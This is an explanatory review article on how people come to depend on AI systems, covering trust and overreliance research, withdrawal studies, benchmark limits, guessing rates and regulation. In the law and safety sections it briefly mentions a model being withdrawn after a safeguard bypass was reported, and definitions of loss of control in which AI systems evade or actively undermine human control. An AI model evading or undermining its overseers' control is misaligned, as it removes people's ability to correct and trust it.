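# Long-term human dependence on AI systems: how it is framed, trusted and governed

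## What it means to depend on an AI system

A person or an institution depends on an AI system when, over time, they have come to rely on it so much that they would do markedly worse without it and could not quickly recover. A programmer can depend on a coding assistant, and a hospital can depend on diagnostic software if it has arranged its wards around it. Most recent research on the subject concerns large language models (LLMs), which write text and code on request and run chatbots such as ChatGPT.

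ChatGPT alone has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, and more than 100 million people pay for it, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). These figures don't show how many users would be badly off without it. Answering that requires distinctions that everyday speech and a fair part of the research blur. For instance, *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) defines over-reliance as "excessive dependence". *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (De Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two terms, but uses "dependence" for any routine use that people keep up because it helps them. Readers who assume that both papers use these words the same way will see disagreements where the researchers have only measured different things.

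### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Research on autopilots and factory controls distinguishes trust from reliance most clearly. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. The definition of trust they found most widely accepted, from a 1995 paper by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party because one expects that party to perform. (Strictly, Lee and See would class willingness as an intention, which comes between attitude and behaviour.) Applied to AI, trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to a system because one expects it to perform, and reliance is acting on the system's output or leaving a task to it. Researchers can observe reliance directly, but they mostly have to ask people about their trust.

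Trust and reliance often go together, but not always. Lee and See draw on a social psychology model in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. An operator may trust the automation but have no time to switch it on, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. People can also rely on a system more than they trust it. De Souza Santos and colleagues surveyed 119 software practitioners, most of whom would not put LLM-written code into production without human review. Yet about half said they often or very often consulted an LLM before documentation or colleagues.

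Trustworthiness is a property of the system rather than its users. Lee and See equate it with what the automation can actually do. That account suits an autopilot but is a little narrow for a chatbot that people tell about their illnesses and marriages. In *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency*, Tran, El-Haj and colleagues (2026) measured perceived trustworthiness under eight headings, including privacy and fairness. On either account, trust can stop matching trustworthiness, because a developer can change a model overnight while its users' attitude stays the same.

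### Misuse, disuse and overreliance

In 1997, Parasuraman, an American psychologist, and Riley, an engineer at Honeywell, set out the typology that most later work starts from. Use means that operators voluntarily turn automation on or off. Misuse means that they rely on it too much, and so monitor or decide poorly; the word doesn't imply ill intent. Disuse means that they neglect automation that would have helped, often because of false alarms. Abuse means that designers and managers automate a function without regard to the effect on human performance, leaving operators with whatever tasks the machine doesn't do.

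Lee and See give examples of the two failures. After the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours, and it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) defines overreliance on language models as adopting a system's output when it is wrong, or delegating to a system when that is undesirable. The paper stresses that overreliance is something a person does, usually unintentionally, as when a programmer accepts code with a security hole despite having the expertise to act otherwise. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes the opposite error, underreliance, as rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both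 errors.

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) offers a rival definition, in which people are over-reliant when they try to follow AI advice on a problem that they would solve more effectively alone. Suppose a doctor follows diagnostic software in 100 cases and the software is wrong in ten. The doctor alone would have got six of those ten right. That makes ten instances of overreliance under the first half of Ibrahim and colleagues' definition, but six under the rival one. The broader definition is better for general purposes, but the narrower one is better for showing the harm the software did to patients.

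Neither definition captures dependence. A driver who has followed an error-free navigation system for ten years has never accepted a wrong route, but could still be unable to cross town without the system.

Counting the driver's dependence as overreliance would hide a practical difference between the two. Warnings and checks help people catch wrong answers, but they do nothing for the driver, who was given only correct ones. A more accurate system makes overreliance rarer and may well deepen dependence, since it gives people fewer reasons to keep a map. There is still some case for using the word more broadly. Leaving every journey to the system could be seen as undesirable delegation, which falls under the second half of Ibrahim and colleagues' definition. They also say that extended use can lead to what they call overdependence, where people use AI more often than necessary and let it replace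 their own judgment and learning.

### A withdrawal test

The natural way to find out whether someone depends on an AI system is to take it away, or to work out what would happen without it. We can then measure how far performance or wellbeing drops, how long recovery takes and what it costs, and which alternatives are available.

Take two programmers, Mara and Jonas, who use the same assistant equally often. All the numbers here are invented.

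| | Mara | Jonas |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to the assistant per day | 40 | 40 |
| Tasks finished per week with it | 10 | 10 |
| Tasks finished in the first week without it | 8 | 3 |
| Gain in each further week | 1 | 0.5 |
| Weeks below normal output | 2 | 14 |
| Tasks lost in all | 3 | 52.5 |
| Alternatives | Documentation, two colleagues who know the code | None |

Mara loses three tasks in total, two in the first week and one in the second. Jonas loses 52.5 over fourteen weeks, seven in the first week and half a task fewer each week after that. Their request logs would look the same. De Souza Santos and colleagues define dependence as routine use of AI because it is useful, so Mara and Jonas both count as dependent.

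Suppose Jonas's employer buys him an equally good rival assistant at the start of week three. He then loses only 13.5 tasks, although his own skill has hardly changed. A withdrawal test therefore has to specify what is withdrawn, because Jonas depends heavily on having some assistant but much less on having this one. Alternatives also shorten recovery, so the three parts overlap. Alternatives are still worth listing separately because they can disappear for reasons unrelated to the user, as when a colleague resigns or one network fault takes down several services at once. The test yields degrees of dependence, so whoever applies it has to choose where "markedly worse" begins and defend that choice.

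There is little real evidence of this kind. De Souza Santos and colleagues asked their practitioners to imagine a working day without LLMs. Forty-five expected to be slower or less efficient. Another 35 expected little or no effect, including one who would go back to Google and Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. A further 19 gave answers that the researchers read as signs of overreliance. One of the 19 said the loss would not matter much because they would wait until the LLM came back, which by the withdrawal test is close to a total drop in output.

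*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which ten frequent users in South Korea, mostly students in their twenties, gave up LLMs for four working days and wrote a diary entry whenever they felt the urge to use one. Their work slowed, often by more than they had expected. They accepted lower standards in their own writing, put tasks off, and turned to other people for help. Some had previously avoided asking others because they didn't want to burden them, and two found that help more useful than the LLM's. One participant compared the four days to living without a dishwasher, and another compared them to having no car.

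The researchers conclude that LLMs have become infrastructure, and that the gaps therefore reflect how work is now organised more than any individual's failing. The study can't show how common these gaps are, because it followed ten people picked for high dependence scores. Four days was also too short to observe recovery, and the study probably understates the drop, since participants could postpone hard tasks until it ended instead of attempting them without an LLM. One said she would not have taken part if a coding assignment had fallen in that week.

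### What people come to depend on a system for

Jonas's case is task dependence: he cannot do the work at the usual level by himself. Epistemic dependence concerns knowledge and judgment. One of the young adults whom Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, questioned felt a need to talk to a chatbot before making a decision. This kind is harder to notice from the inside, because the judgment that has moved to the system is the same judgment that a person would use to check it. (How far such abilities really fade is a question for studies of deskilling.)

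Emotional dependence means needing a system for comfort or company to a degree that harms daily life or displaces other people. Being fond of a system is not enough to count as dependence. The sign to look for is a drop in wellbeing, since performance may not change.

Institutional dependence is a property of the whole organisation and can't be explained by the habits of its staff alone. Every clerk in an insurance office might be able to handle a claim by hand, yet the office might still be unable to process a week's claims without the software. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes an organisation that has the legal authority and physical means to switch a system off but no workable alternative to it. Such an organisation can still withdraw, but the consequences would be too severe.

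### What questionnaires can show

Dependence is usually measured with questionnaires, since few people will give up their tools for a researcher. One such questionnaire, the LLM-D12, has twelve items. Six measure instrumental dependency, the need for an LLM in tasks and decisions ("Without it, I feel less confident when making decisions"). The other six measure relationship dependency, the reliance on an LLM for companionship ("It helps me feel less alone, reducing the need to talk to others"). Respondents rate each item from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree), with no neutral midpoint, so the score for each half ranges from 6 to 36.

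Tran and colleagues gave a Spanish version of the LLM-D12 to 386 people. A statistical model with two dimensions fitted the answers clearly better than a model with one, as it had in earlier English and Arabic samples. The dimensions share about a third of their variance, but someone can score high on one and low on the other. Most rival scales are based on addiction research. They include items on preoccupation, loss of control and withdrawal symptoms, and give a single severity score. Tran and colleagues object that this score may be the same for someone who uses an LLM heavily to work faster and someone who uses it to relieve loneliness. The same objection applies to the overall LLM-D12 score, which is the sum of the two dimension scores under the scoring key in *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model* (2026).

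The items are about feelings and habits. A couple concern being without the system, and none covers how long recovery would take. The Spanish averages were also low, even though the researchers had admitted only people who used an LLM almost daily or felt significantly dependent on one. The most strongly endorsed item averaged 3.08, where 3 means "somewhat disagree".

Milton and colleagues found a similar mismatch, using other scales, among 290 Americans aged 18 to 25. Seventy-four agreed that they were dependent on AI chatbots, yet on average these 74 disagreed with the items on existing dependence scales. They used chatbots several times a day, while the rest used them several times a week, but the groups did not differ in session length. Perhaps the scales, which derive from clinical ones, miss an ordinary kind of dependence. Or perhaps young people say "dependent" when they mean "I use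 it constantly"; chronic use was one of the three factors they named, along with efficiency and handing over their thinking. The data fit both readings, and only a withdrawal study could tell them apart. Self-report is the best available evidence of unease, comfort and loneliness, but it is weak evidence of what people can do unaided, because they may never have tried.

### Three cases

A bookkeeper who uses a calculator all day relies on it almost completely. If it breaks, the work slows sharply, but getting a replacement takes minutes and costs very little. Because recovery is so easy, the bookkeeper depends on that calculator only slightly.

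A patient with a chronic illness depends on medical care, because losing it could be disastrous and the patient could not become a physician in time. In a remote village with a single practice, the patient also depends on that particular doctor, but in a city with many doctors, hardly at all. Few people would call the patient's situation a fault. The definition describes a condition, and whether that condition is bad depends on other factors, such as how good the care is and whether the patient would choose the arrangement knowing the risks.

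The third case is a person who says that they cannot get through the day without a chatbot. That statement alone does little to establish whether they are dependent. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use LLMs in practice, does not count very long conversations, calling the AI a friend, or even preferring it to other help as dependency, so long as the person still functions independently and the other help remains available. The test is how the person copes with a day without the chatbot. If they are restless and complain but still go to work and ring a sister in the evening, that is attachment or habit. If they miss work, speak to nobody and are no better a week later, they are emotionally dependent in the full sense. A researcher could hardly take the chatbot away from someone who might be in the second position, so in the cases that matter most the evidence will have to come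 from accidental outages and from what the person and those around them report.

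## Why a capable system is not automatically one to rely on

People usually come to depend on an AI system without planning to. They start by using one that does a task well, and conclude from its performance that people should rely on it for that task. The evidence of good performance is usually a result on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score and compare AI systems.

Getting from the score to the conclusion takes at least five more premises:

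1. The conditions of the test resemble the conditions of use.
2. People using the system do as well as the system does alone.
3. Users can notice the system's errors, and can tolerate the ones they miss.
4. The system will stay available and keep behaving the same way.
5. Users lose nothing they need by handing the task over.

Researchers can measure the first three today, though they often don't. They can measure only the past record for the fourth, because the rest is a prediction about what companies and governments will do. Testing the fifth takes months or years.

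### Test conditions and real use

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that uses unfamiliar puzzle environments to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, the model earned that score with connecting software that rival developers could not use. It scored 62.7% on the benchmark's standard setup. Both figures are accurate, but a company whose setup resembles the standard one should plan around the lower figure.

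Test conditions can also make a system look worse than it is. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored only 48% in high-school mathematics on a leaderboard that has models answer multiple-choice questions with just a letter. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) let it write out its answers freely, as a chatbot normally would, and it did well at mathematics.

Test scores also may not carry over to the products that the public uses. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) finds this for scores obtained through an API, the connection that programmers use. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) finds that the format of a test, as well as the model's capability, affects the failures measured when consumer health AI does triage, the decision about how urgently someone needs care.

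This premise is the easiest of the five to check. An organisation can run a few hundred of its own past cases through the system, exactly as its staff would, and compare the result with the published score. But past cases are already written up, so this check skips a step of real use, in which a person has to work out what to tell the system.

### What people achieve with the system

The best-known trial of the general public using LLMs as medical assistants is by Andrew Bean of the Oxford Internet Institute and colleagues. They first circulated it as *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, and *Nature Medicine* published it in 2026 as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*.

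Doctors wrote ten medical scenarios for the trial. One described a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out, and another described a new mother who is constantly out of breath and exhausted. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 members of the public to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members used whatever they liked, such as an online search. Participants had to identify the likely condition and choose a next step, such as seeing a GP or going to an emergency department. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

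*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) recounts a study in which AI models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the control group. The results for choosing the next step get less attention, although they matter more to a patient. The models alone were right in 56.3% of cases and their users in fewer than 44.2%, again no better than the control group. The failure to identify conditions therefore arose almost entirely in the interaction between model and user, but the models were often wrong about the next step even without users.

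The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) lists three causes. Users often didn't know what information the model needed. Slight changes in wording produced very different answers. The models also mixed good and bad information, which users struggled to tell apart. Some people also misunderstood or ignored the advice, according to an AFP report in Free Malaysia Today, *AI chatbots give bad health advice, research finds* (2026).

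Doctors ask questions when information is missing. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* argues that the models had enough knowledge to ask but no objective that would make them do so, because training teaches a model to continue the text it is given and doesn't account for missing information. If that is right, much of the shortfall is a design flaw that developers could fix without adding medical knowledge.

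The trial's results call for caution for two reasons. First, participants acted out someone else's illness, and it is hard to say which way this biased the results, because real patients know their symptoms better but aren't given a clear description of them. Second, the models date from 2024, and no one appears to have repeated the trial with members of the public using models from 2026.

*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises the nearest newer evidence, which comes from doctors. In a first randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though GPT-4 did well alone. In a second, on managing patients, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than those without but took longer, and they did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues tested the AI as a first opinion and as a second opinion. Both arrangements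 improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but doctors using the AI still had no clear advantage over the AI alone. Meta-analyses from the same year also find that doctors do better with a model on average, but the effects vary considerably between studies and there is a substantial risk of publication bias. The results are therefore better for doctors than for the public, but the model's own score does not show what either group will achieve with it.

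#### Turning a benchmark into conversations

ChatBench tests the same premise outside medicine. Chang and colleagues took 396 questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark on which most large developers have reported scores. They recruited 650 online workers for the main study. Each worker answered three questions alone and then nine with an unnamed chatbot, which was either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. Workers earned ten cents for each correct answer. Some had to try each of the nine questions themselves before using the chatbot, while the rest could use it immediately. Each model also answered every question 50 times by itself.

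When the models answered alone in free text, GPT-4o beat Llama by an average of 25 percentage points. The gap was 9 points among people who went straight to the chatbot and 5 among those who tried the question first. In mathematics, people with GPT-4o did better than people alone but worse than GPT-4o alone. The model's accuracy on a given question also poorly predicted how accurately people would answer it with the model's help. The correlation was about 0.45, but it would have been at least 0.88 if the two accuracies had differed only by chance.

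Only 34% of conversations followed the pattern a benchmark assumes, with the user entering the question roughly as written and submitting the model's answer. Chang and colleagues examined more than 300 conversations in which the user got a question wrong that GPT-4o always got right alone. GPT-4o had given the right answer in only 36% of them, no clear answer in 43%, and a wrong one in 21%. Users rejecting good advice therefore explain only a minority of these failures. More often, people had asked a related but different question or left out a number the problem needed, much as in the Oxford trial.

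The chatbot still helped more than it hurt. Among workers who tried a question first, it corrected 54% of their wrong answers and spoiled 10% of their right ones. If those rates held for everyone, someone who gets 50 out of 100 questions right alone would end up with 72, losing five right answers and gaining 27. Someone who gets 90 right alone would lose nine and gain about five. The break-even point is about 84 right answers. The rates must vary with ability, but people who are better at a task have more right answers to lose.

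Trials like these are expensive, so Chang and colleagues also trained a model to imitate their users. On questions it had not seen, its results with GPT-4o correlated with those of real users at 0.63, compared with 0.49 for GPT-4o's score alone. With Llama, the correlation rose only from 0.61 to 0.65. Such a simulator could screen out bad designs early, but it is not accurate enough to replace people.

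### Errors that users can notice and tolerate

A system that admits when it doesn't know something is much easier to rely on than one that guesses. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures the difference with a set of hard factual questions. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* takes the questions a model did not answer correctly and defines the "hallucination rate" as the share where the model gave a wrong answer instead of a partial one or none, so the rate really measures guessing. In autumn 2026 the lowest rates were 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. GPT-6 Astra's rate was 51% in September, on a slightly earlier set of questions, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

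The model with the most right answers also guessed more often than a model with fewer. Claude Fable 5.1, from the developer Anthropic, answered 68% of the questions correctly, more than any other model. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 46, so it was wrong on about 22% of the questions. That gives a guessing rate, the share of questions not answered correctly on which it gave a wrong answer, of nearly 70%. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54, and the same arithmetic gives about 59% right and under 5% wrong.

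Which of the two to rely on depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. For a user who can't check the answers, Fable 5.1 gives nine more right answers per hundred questions and about seventeen more wrong ones. It is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right one does good. That may be true for someone collecting ideas for a pub quiz, but it is unlikely to be true for a pharmacist looking up doses.

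Overall rankings give little weight to whether a model avoids guessing. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Claude Opus 5 took first place in the firm's Intelligence Index in July 2026 while its guessing rate rose 14 points to 50%. According to Raschka, who tracks how the firm builds the index, not guessing counts for 5% of the total in version 5.0. At that weight, cutting a model's guessing rate from 50% to 4% would add only about 2.3 points out of 100 to its score.

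Many benchmarks don't penalize wrong answers. Artificial Analysis (2025) points out that this encourages developers to build models that attempt every question, much as students do when an exam has no negative marking. The firm adds that a failed attempt can be useful in some work, such as programming. A test will often show that code doesn't run, whereas an invented date in a biography looks just like a real one.

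Developers' own error figures need the same care. OpenAI's launch post first listed a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI changed it to 2% within hours, as Fortune (2026) found from archived copies. OpenAI described its changes as fixes meant to give the best estimate of performance. Neither figure contradicts Artificial Analysis's 51%, because Artificial Analysis excludes every question the model answers correctly when it calculates its rate.

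None of these rates measures whether users would catch the errors. A researcher can measure that by planting known mistakes in a system's output and counting how many of them users find. The Oxford trial gives little reason for optimism that the public would catch errors. But ChatBench's users sometimes picked the right answer after the model had got it wrong, especially with the weaker model, which made more mistakes.

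### Staying the same, and what users give up

Claude Fable 5 went on general release in June 2026. Three days later the US government forced Anthropic to make it unavailable, after someone reported a way round its safeguards, according to the blogger Zvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anyone who had reorganised their work around its benchmark scores that week had to change back. (How well organisations could cope with a longer withdrawal is a separate matter.)

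A model's behavior can also vary while it remains on sale. Fable 5's safety filters pass certain requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reports that Anthropic put this at fewer than 5% of sessions, while Artificial Analysis measured about 8% in its own tests. Upgrades can also change behavior. The 14-point rise in guessing came with the move from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, so an archive that had picked the older model for its caution would have got a higher-ranked model that suited it less. Rerunning a private set of test cases after every update will reveal a change like that, but it won't predict the next one.

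Benchmarks are least relevant to the fifth premise, that users lose nothing they need. Testing it requires measuring how people perform unaided before they start using a system and again after months of use, and judging what they need. An experienced accountant who lets software sort receipts probably loses very little, but a trainee may miss the practice that teaches accountants to spot a false receipt. Evidence on skill loss is needed to judge how often this matters.

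### Benchmarks in law and purchasing

The European Union's 2024 AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". A model falls in this class if it has high-impact capabilities, which regulators are to assess with technical tools, including benchmarks. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. An annex lists what the European Commission should consider when it designates a model, including benchmark results, the model's size and autonomy, and its number of users.

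Here a high score brings a developer more scrutiny, so the law does not treat capability as a reason to rely on the model. The Act comes closer to doing so in its rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Providers must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, and the Commission is to encourage benchmarks for measuring it. A personnel department can learn from the instructions how accurate the software is, but not how accurate its recruiters will be when they use it. Providers must also collect performance data throughout a system's lifetime, and nothing prevents them from including how well people perform when they use it.

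Buyers use benchmarks more loosely. For *More than marketing?* (2024), Amelia Hardy and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had used benchmarks in their work or had decided against it. The interviewees treated scores as a sign of which model was ahead, but those who worked on products or policy often found them inadequate for real decisions. Comparisons of price and score are still common. The Decoder reported that Fable 5 cost twice as much as its predecessor and scored 5.7% higher on an index, and advised companies to consider which uses justified the difference. ChatBench gives those companies reason to ask how much of the 5.7% gain would remain when their staff used the model. Chang and colleagues note that a small model on the buyer's own device may be the better choice if people do almost as well with it.

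### Testing people and systems together, over time

Adam Mahdi, the senior author of the Oxford trial, wants developers to test AI systems on diverse, real users before release, as drug companies must test new medicines. In medicine, a 2022 guideline called DECIDE-AI already covers an early stage of such testing. It sets out what researchers should report when they first try an AI decision aid on a small scale with real clinicians and patients, including how the clinicians used it.

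A single session can't show how people use an algorithm once the novelty has gone. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) makes recommendations for experiments in which people see an algorithm's advice repeatedly, including which effect to estimate. Choosing that effect is difficult because earlier exposure can change later decisions. A radiologist who has seen the software's output on 200 scans may read the next one differently even with the software switched off. If a trial alternates aided and unaided scans for the same radiologist, the unaided scans may not show how that person would have worked without ever using the software.

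Researchers could avoid this problem by randomising whole departments. Suppose a group of twenty hospitals wants to adopt a diagnostic assistant. Ten start at once and ten wait a year. At the start, after three months and after twelve, the researchers compare accuracy and time per case, check how many planted errors the doctors catch, and have everyone read a few scans unaided. They also run the assistant alone on the same scans. The trial would test the second and third premises directly and give initial evidence on the fifth.

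An obvious objection to a twelve-month trial is that the model being tested may no longer be on sale when the trial ends. Anthropic, for example, had moved from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 by the autumn of the same year. Results about working habits, such as whether doctors record their own opinion before they see the software's, would still be useful because those habits can outlast several models. For results that depend on the particular model, the hospitals would have to run shorter tests after each update.

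### The cost of refusing a better system

Supporters of faster adoption can fairly answer much of this by pointing out that warranted reliance requires capability, and that gains in capability remove many errors outright. A model that knows no medicine cannot give a correct diagnosis, however carefully someone questions it. GPT-6 Astra had a guessing rate of 51%, down from 92% for OpenAI's previous model, and gave slightly more right answers. If a model always answered correctly, however badly people put the question, the main mistake left to users would be ignoring it.

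Declining to use an AI system can also harm people. Suppose the doctors in one hospital misdiagnose 500 patients a year without an AI assistant and 400 with it. If the hospital waits two years for perfect evidence, its doctors will misdiagnose 200 more patients than they would have with the assistant. The right comparison is with the care patients would otherwise get, and a system can make many mistakes and still improve on that care.

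The trials with doctors even support the argument that if doctor and AI together do no better than the AI alone, perhaps the doctor should be left out. That argument depends heavily on the first premise, however. In the Oxford trial, the models did best when they received a complete scenario that a doctor had written, and someone has to examine the patient before writing one.

Capability is also necessary only up to a point. On 44% of ChatBench's questions, people using the weak Llama model did better than the model did alone. A system warrants reliance if people do better with it than with the alternatives they have, and a model some way down the rankings can meet that standard. Even a top-ranked model can fail to meet it. Oxford participants given models that could name the right condition 95% of the time did no better than those who went without them.

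The hospital's case for adoption depends on the figure of 400, which could only have come from a study of its doctors using the assistant. If the hospital has such a figure, it should not wait for certainty about the rest. If it has only the assistant's own score, the twenty-hospital design is a reasonable compromise, because half the hospitals get any benefit immediately, and comparing them with the other half shows whether there is one.

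## Why long-term dependence is easy to overlook

If the researchers in the twenty-hospital trial left out the scans that doctors read unaided, they could report fewer errors and satisfied doctors without learning whether the doctors could still read scans well when the software was down.

A study's question, unit of analysis and time span determine whether it can detect dependence. Measuring the quality of an AI's answers doesn't show how people would manage without them. Research that examines single answers will miss changes in a person, and even research on individuals may miss changes in a hospital. Overreliance can be measured in an afternoon, but skills take much longer to fade. People who describe AI in one of five common ways often make these choices without noticing.

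### AI as a tool

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks. The paper distinguishes the risk of people "deliberately using or misusing AI as a tool", for instance to build malware, from the risk of dangers that come from a system's capabilities. The word "tool" works well there because it implies a person who decided to act and whom a court can hold to account.

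Comparing AI to a tool works less well for ordinary office use. Using a hammer leaves a carpenter's workshop unchanged, but an office that drafts its letters with a language model may stop teaching juniors to draft, let its templates go out of date and hire fewer people who write well. No single letter causes this, so anyone who looks at one use at a time will see nothing wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues describe language models as less like tools and more like "thought partners". That is closer to how people use them, although, unlike most partners, a model can be replaced overnight by the company that supplies it.

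### AI as a productivity gain

A 2025 report by the US National Bureau of Economic Research and OpenAI found that about 70% of ChatGPT traffic had nothing to do with work. Chalkidis and Søgaard object that the report treats growth in this use as a welfare gain, because ChatGPT is a cheap replacement for services and human contact, without considering whether replacing them could do harm.

The gains can be real. Someone who could never afford a lawyer may now understand their tenancy agreement. But measuring what people achieve with a system doesn't show what they can still achieve without it. Suppose an analyst writes 10 reports a month alone and 15 with an AI assistant. A year later, she writes 16 with it but could write only 7 alone. Her employer's figures show only the rise from 15 to 16, but losing the assistant would now reduce her output by 9 reports a month instead of 5.

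Some studies do take the AI system away. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cites a review by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, in which several studies found that people did better while they had generative AI. Once they lost access, they had no advantage over others and sometimes did worse. Only doing worse points to a loss, because people whose advantage ends when the tool is removed may be no worse off than if they had never used it.

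### Reliance as a matter of user choice

One of Saeri and colleagues' experts, writing about the loss of human agency, held the user "primarily responsible". The expert concluded that practical remedies therefore depend on users' knowledge of AI and on their critical thinking when they hand over a task. This view has some merit, because people use the same product in very different ways and adults are entitled to decide which of their own tasks to hand over.

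Users, though, decide one task at a time whether to hand work over to AI. Each decision can be sensible even if the user never considers what several thousand of them add up to. The same expert mentions "sticky defaults" and lock-in, which make later decisions less free than the first.

Many people also can't choose whether to use AI systems. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) describes workers being forced to use chatbots and argues that this gradually reduces their ability to do their jobs independently. For most of the 24 risks, the experts as a group assigned at most moderate responsibility to users and the most to governments, regulators and the developers of general-purpose models. One expert pointed out that firms that license a model from its developer can ignore even effective measures against overreliance.

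### Safety as the absence of harmful outputs

Chalkidis found in an earlier survey that the leading developers' alignment work is based on helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness, aims that Anthropic researchers set out in 2021. Much of the resulting safety work consists of checking replies. This is valuable because a reply that explains how to make a nerve agent is dangerous in itself, and evaluators can grade replies in bulk.

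A person can come to depend on an AI system through thousands of replies that no evaluator would object to, many of which would score well for helpfulness. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) argues that training AI systems for immediate helpfulness may undermine the long-term abilities of the people they are meant to help.

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that the most under-recognised failures look like normal operation, arise from several components together, build up over time and make it harder for people to catch errors. Organisations rarely adopt a system that is obviously broken, so in their view a system competent enough to earn routine trust may be more dangerous. They propose that organisations record how long reviewers spend on each case and how many planted errors they find. The paper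 is an opinion piece, with no new data and no estimate of how common such failures are, but those two measurements would be easy to collect.

### Loss of control as a sudden event

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident", according to a California State Assembly analysis. The incident can be a model evading the control of its developer or user. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains.

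Lawmakers had good reason to base reporting rules on incidents, because a reporting deadline has to run from a specific day. But a tax authority could hand more of its decisions to software each year until it could no longer collect taxes without it. No one would discover this dependence on a particular day, so there would be no incident to report.

The preference for sudden events has a philosophical version. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who takes catastrophe to mean "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events". Kasirzadeh sets against this an accumulative path, on which smaller harms add up until they pass a critical threshold. (Research on gradual disempowerment applies a similar idea to whole societies.)

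Some official definitions of loss of control could include long-term dependence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* counts both passively ceding control and AI systems actively undermining it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, which could happen slowly. But it covers weakened critical thinking separately, under risks to human autonomy.

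### How fewer errors can hide dependence

Researchers on overreliance study what people do with AI, but their usual definition makes dependence harder to notice because its first half covers only the wrong answers that people accept. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, uses the same definition.

Suppose a user asks a system 100 questions and accepts all 100 answers. If the system is right 80% of the time, the user accepts 20 wrong answers. After an upgrade, it is right 99% of the time, and the user accepts one wrong answer. Overreliance, measured by the number of wrong answers accepted, has fallen by 95%, but the user still works out none of the answers.

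The upgrade also leaves a careful user with less practice. Suppose she catches half of the wrong answers and works those problems out herself. She used to work out ten problems per hundred questions, and now works out one per two hundred. She may get even less practice than that, because Ibrahim and colleagues expect the errors of more capable systems to be harder to spot. They conclude that better AI makes it more important to measure overreliance. That is fair for the errors that remain, but measuring overreliance won't show how much practice the user has lost.

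One of Ibrahim and colleagues' proposals would make the problem worse if researchers used it alone. For open-ended tasks, they suggest calling reliance appropriate when a person relies on the model and gets the result they wanted. The user who accepts everything would then go from 80 cases of appropriate reliance to 99, which looks close to ideal. They do treat overdependence as a separate pattern that can arise without overreliance, but to detect it, researchers would also need to know how many of the 100 questions the user could answer alone.

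Incident records have a similar gap because they only include cases where something went wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models label 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database, and overreliance accounted for a sustained share of incidents between 2015 and 2025. But many firms could forget how to run their payroll by hand without appearing in the database until the software failed.

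### What developers and technical researchers write about

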